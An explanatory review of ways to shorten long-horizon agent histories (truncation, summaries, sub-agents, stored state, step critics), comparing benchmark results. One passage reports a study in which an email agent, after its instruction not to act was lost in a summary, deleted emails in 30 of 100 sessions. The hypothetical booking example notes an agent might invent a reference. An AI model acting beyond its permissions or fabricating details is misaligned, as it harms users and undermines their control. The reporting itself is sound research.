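An agent can work through a long task in a short context window if the surrounding program keeps shortening the history. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues note that shortening puts correctness at some risk. Each method also serves as a rough experiment. If accuracy rises when the method removes a certain kind of text, that text was probably doing harm. But most methods reduce the token count and remove both old mistakes and useful facts at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change affected accuracy.

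### What each method removes

Truncation discards whole turns, oldest first, until the rest fits in the context window. Sinha and colleagues' sliding window worked this way. Programs usually keep the standing instructions and the user's original request.

Deleting old tool results is more selective. The program keeps the agent's reasoning and calls but replaces the results of old calls with placeholders. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) calls this observation masking. A booking agent would still see that it had searched for hotels and which dates it had used, but not the results.

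In compaction, a model summarises the work so far and the program starts a fresh context from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary no longer reaches the model. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) says that exact numbers and exceptions to rules tend to be lost first.

A main agent can also hand a subtask to a sub-agent, often the same model with an empty context, and receive only a report. The agent or the program can also store facts outside the context, in a file or a fixed record, and read them later.

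| Method | What leaves the context | Causes it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | All early turns | Length effect; self-conditioning, as old mistakes drop out |
| Deleting old tool results | What the tools returned | Length effect |
| Summarising | Exact values, exceptions, original wording | Length effect; self-conditioning, unless the summary repeats the mistake |
| Sub-agents | The steps behind each report | Length effect; self-conditioning, as failed attempts stay with the sub-agent |
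| External state | Text the program removes after storing the facts | Length effect; error propagation, if later steps read a correct stored value |

The first four methods don't repair a wrong result that later steps depend on. A summary can make the error harder to spot. For example, "Hotel booked in Newark" would enter the new context as a fact, without the search that might have revealed the mistake.

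### Truncation, pruning and summaries on AppWorld

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of shortening the history on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated applications such as a phone and a payment service. MiniMax-M3 acted as the agent and wrote the summaries. It attempted 168 tasks twice each, with a context budget of 4,096 tokens for the shortened histories.

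Of the five summarising prompts, one came from the agent program OpenClaw, one from another agent program, Hermes, and two from ACON, an earlier research method. The researchers wrote the fifth, TRACE, themselves. They also tested LLMLingua-2, which uses a small model to decide which individual tokens to keep.

| Method | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
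| Full history | 85.7 | 77.4 | 16.6 |
| TRACE summary | 77.1 | 67.3 | 19.6 |
| OpenClaw summary | 71.4 | 59.5 | 23.8 |
| Token pruning | 68.2 | 57.7 | 20.9 |
| Hermes summary | 65.2 | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Truncation | 63.7 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| ACON summary, fuller | 62.5 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| ACON summary, shorter | 62.2 | 47.0 | 30.4 |

Every method lost accuracy, mostly on the harder tasks. Truncation scored 92.1 on easy tasks, close to the full history's 95.6, but 33.3 on hard ones, where the full history scored 75.4. The last column measures instability. With the fuller ACON prompt, more than a third of the tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other, so a single run would be weak evidence of whether the agent could do them.

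Truncation had the lowest peak input but needed many more steps on medium and hard tasks, probably because the agent had to fetch discarded data again. On hard tasks, TRACE took about as many steps as the full history, and its peak input was less than half as large.

Neither truncation nor summarising is always better. On another 147 tasks, truncation matched or slightly beat summarising at budgets of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. It fell far behind only at the tightest budget, where it scored 42.2 percent and summarising scored 72.8 percent. Truncation does less harm in AppWorld because the agent can query the applications again for information that was cut.

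Summarizing the history can make an agent less reliable. Min and colleagues restored the same moment in a session and let the agent continue from either the raw recent history or a summary of it. With the summary, the first action failed about 11 percentage points more often, and the agent then repeated more of its earlier calls. In another test, at the point where a run had ended, the agent chose to stop in 44.6 percent of samples when given a summary under a 2,000-token budget, compared with 66.6 percent with the full history and 77.2 percent with truncation. The agent seems to have lost track of where it was in the task. The paired continuations isolate the effect of the summary well, but they don't show whether the summary left something out or the model misused what it contained.

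TRACE builds on these continuations. It picks the one of several summaries that causes the fewest failed or repeated actions, and has a model rewrite the summarising prompt to produce more summaries like it. The resulting prompt also worked with a second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which scored 84.5 with it and 82.7 with the full history. The same model scored 46.1 with OpenClaw's prompt and 58.3 with truncation. Part of the TRACE prompt's advantage may come from its AppWorld-specific advice, such as which function finds a relative's contact details and how to end a task.

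### Summaries in much longer sessions

Current agents can use far more than 4,096 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries at realistic lengths. Its agents reproduced research papers (PaperBench), rebuilt programs (ProgramBench) and trained small models (PostTrainBench). The software summarised the history once it reached a threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

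For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which accept a million tokens, the threshold made no measurable difference. At 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. The study used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed moderate losses.

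No other method beat an ordinary summary by the same model. Deleting old tool results came close on PaperBench, and Salle and colleagues cite *The Complexity Trap* as finding that deletion matched summarising on software repair at lower cost. Some evidence suggests that deleting too much hurts performance. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) compared a managed history with two simpler ones on 93 computer tasks. Keeping only the latest screenshot scored 6.6 points lower than the managed history, and keeping every screenshot scored 5.5 points lower, but each setting was run only once and differences of that size could be due to chance.

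Deleting the model's earlier reasoning has mixed effects. It cut GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt Claude Opus 4.6. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average reward on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718. Most of that gain came from security tasks, and the score on coding tasks hardly changed. Reasoning is probably safe to delete when the facts it contains also appear elsewhere, as the results for the MD5 agent and the Qwen3 thinking models suggested.

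Salle and colleagues explain the frontier models' resilience in the same way. The agents could reread code and results that a summary had dropped, because these were on disk, but the user's rules were not. ProgramBench sets three rules, which forbid copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

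In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what an agent does once such a rule is gone. They asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told. Before the history was summarised, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, when a message only told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so losing the rule was not the only cause.

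Across a larger set of tests, summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17 percent of such instructions on average. Wang and colleagues then tried the simplest form of external state. A separate step extracted the instructions and attached them to every summary, which raised the share kept to above 90 percent.

### Sub-agents and the size of each context

Sub-agents reduce the amount any one context has to hold, though they may not reduce the total work. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) argues that the peak size of a single context matters more for accuracy than the total number of tokens used.

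*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm. The main agent sets a goal, such as picking up a cup, and a sub-agent inspects images, chooses a grip and corrects failed attempts. The sub-agent reports the outcome, the reason for it, the current image and any unresolved problems. The baseline was a single agent that did all of this in one conversation, with the same model, tools and instructions. Each version ran 40 tasks three times, for a total of 120 episodes.

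| Measure, per episode | With sub-agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Model calls | 41.6 | 41.1 |
| Largest input | 27,450 tokens | 95,740 tokens |
| Total tokens | 597,000 | 2,909,000 |
| API cost | $0.51 | $1.22 |

Removing the sub-agents multiplied total tokens by 4.9, because every call resent the whole conversation, but multiplied cost by only 2.4. The sub-agents clearly saved money, but their higher success count, 54 against 49, could easily be due to chance. Both setups made nearly the same number of calls, so the experiment is a useful comparison of context size at a fixed step count, which Mittal's study of step counts lacked. However, the single agent's context was longer and also contained its own failed attempts, so a real difference in success could come from length or from self-conditioning.

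The main agent also depends on the sub-agent's report. If a booking sub-agent reports "hotel booked" without the city, the main agent can't detect that the sub-agent chose Newark. Agents with separate contexts also need a shared record of the task. In *HyMem* (2026), isolating subtasks was not enough, and the agent also needed stored goals and milestones.

### Dropping goals and dropping progress

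In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) describe CarryOn, a system that replaces old history with two kinds of stored information: records of finished work, such as a saved document or a table of prices, and a list of current goals, constraints and unresolved problems. It keeps recent interactions in full. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 40 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and then hid one part at a time from the agent.

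| What the agent could see | Partial score | Fully completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default history, no added shortening | 50.3 | 22.5% | – |
| Recent messages only | 37.4 | 15.0% | – |
| Ordinary summary | 44.9 | 15.0% | – |
| CarryOn | 55.9 | 22.5% | 282 |
| CarryOn, goals and constraints hidden | 44.0 | 17.5% | 274 |
| CarryOn, finished work hidden | 44.6 | 25.0% | 349 |

Hiding either the records of finished work or the goals and constraints lowered the partial score by about 11 to 12 points. Without the records, the agent made 24 percent more calls, because it had to recover or redo what it had done. In one task it had already matched 15 prizes to their prices. After the records disappeared, it treated the prices as unconfirmed, extracted the catalogue again and zoomed in on the same page. Without the goals and constraints, it finished less of the task but made about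 as many calls as usual, which makes the loss harder to detect from outside.

The completion rates are less informative, since one task changes the rate by 2.5 points and the version without finished work completed one more task than full CarryOn. Across the whole benchmark, CarryOn raised the partial score from 43.9 to 49.7 and used 52 percent fewer tokens.

### Checking a step before it runs

Shortening the history can't stop an agent from making a plausible mistake on a fresh input. In a retail test, a customer wanted to exchange a camera for the model with the most zoom. Qwen3-8B found the right camera and immediately ordered the exchange, charging a credit card. The service accepted the call. The customer then asked to pay by PayPal, but the service no longer allowed a change.

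In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model to catch such actions before they run. They ran an agent five times on each of 500 retail tasks and had larger models, which were given the intended solution, label every action as valid or faulty. They then trained small Qwen3 models to predict those labels from only what the agent could see at that step. If the critic labels an action faulty, the agent receives the critic's reasons and proposes another action.

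The 4-billion-parameter critic should mainly reduce error propagation, because later steps can't build on a mistake it has prevented. Across four customer-service domains, Qwen3-32B's success rate in a single run was almost the same without the critic (31.7 percent) as with it (31.8 percent), but its pass^4, the rate of success in all four runs, rose from 11.5 to 15.9 percent.

The results behind that average are very uneven. On telehealth, which has only 20 tasks, pass^4 rose from 6 to 25 percent. It rose slightly on retail, stayed level on telecom and fell from 15.2 to 12.0 percent on airline bookings. Saeidi and colleagues also report an average of 19.5 with an 8-billion-parameter critic, but the detailed scores are identical to those of a different agent with the same critic, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

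Training the agent on successful runs that the critic had checked gave a clearer gain. For Qwen3-8B, pass^4 on retail rose from 5.2 to 14.8 percent. Training on successful runs without the critic reached 12.2 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on the critic. Adding the critic again at run time lowered the score from 14.8 to 13.0 percent.

A check requires at least one more model call per proposed action, plus another round for every objection. The critic also has to process the history, and it can't reuse the agent's key-value cache because its weights differ from the agent's. More rounds used more tokens but didn't steadily improve reliability. Qwen3-32B did best with three rounds and the trained 4-billion-parameter agent with four.

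A critic's false alarms can outweigh its benefit. GPT-4.1 as critic wrongly flagged about two thirds of correct actions, and pass^4 fell to 6.0 percent. The trained 4-billion-parameter critic wrongly flagged about 18 percent. A program could limit the harm by checking only calls that change something, such as bookings and refunds.

Some checks can use fixed rules instead of a critic's judgement. In *HARBOR* (2026), an agent that trained robot controllers had to pass validation gates between stages. When the researchers removed the gates, a rendering defect went unnoticed and only 6 of 10 runs succeeded at each of two main stages.

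### A booking reference needed 40 steps later

Suppose a travel agent books a hotel at step 12 and the service returns a booking reference of letters and digits. At step 20, the program summarises the history as "Hotel booked in New York, 13 to 16 March, pool and wifi included." At step 52, the traveller asks for an extra night, but the function that changes a booking requires the reference, which the summary left out.

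If the service can list the traveller's bookings, the agent can recover the reference with one extra call. If it can't, the agent has to ask the traveller, and a less careful agent might invent a reference or make a second booking. Truncation would also lose the reference. Deleting old tool results would too, unless the agent had repeated the reference in one of its own messages. A sub-agent would have to include the reference in its report.

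Let k be the chance that the reference survives, f the chance that the agent can recover it if it doesn't, and a_short and a_long the accuracy of the step from a short and a full context when the reference is available. The full context is safer when

a_long > a_short · [k + (1 − k)·f].

With a_short = 0.98, a_long = 0.90 and k = 0.8, the short context succeeds 78 percent of the time if the agent can't recover the reference. It does better than the full context only if f exceeds about 0.59. Repeated summaries make k smaller. If each summary independently keeps the reference with a probability of 0.95, the reference survives 15 summaries only 46 percent of the time. Real losses may be less independent, since the ProgramBench rules that survived the first summary tended to survive later ones.

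A booking agent should always store the reference in a fixed field outside the summary, because this would bring k close to 1 and use only a few tokens. But this works only for details that someone knows will matter. *KVMem* (2026) argues that summarizing means choosing what to keep before later questions and tool results are known. The traveller's passing remark that a companion can't climb stairs might seem irrelevant until the hotel offers a room change.

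Keeping the full history in context is therefore safer when later steps may need exact details that nobody can list in advance, the agent can't easily fetch them again, and the session stays within the model's usable length for that kind of lookup. If the session needs YaRN, a_long has to be measured with YaRN on. A shorter context is better when files or applications hold the state, or when much of the history is out of date, like the flight results for the traveller's old date.

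Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and included its location in each summary, so that the agent could look up anything the summary left out. This didn't improve on ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A file helps only if the agent detects that something is missing and looks for it.
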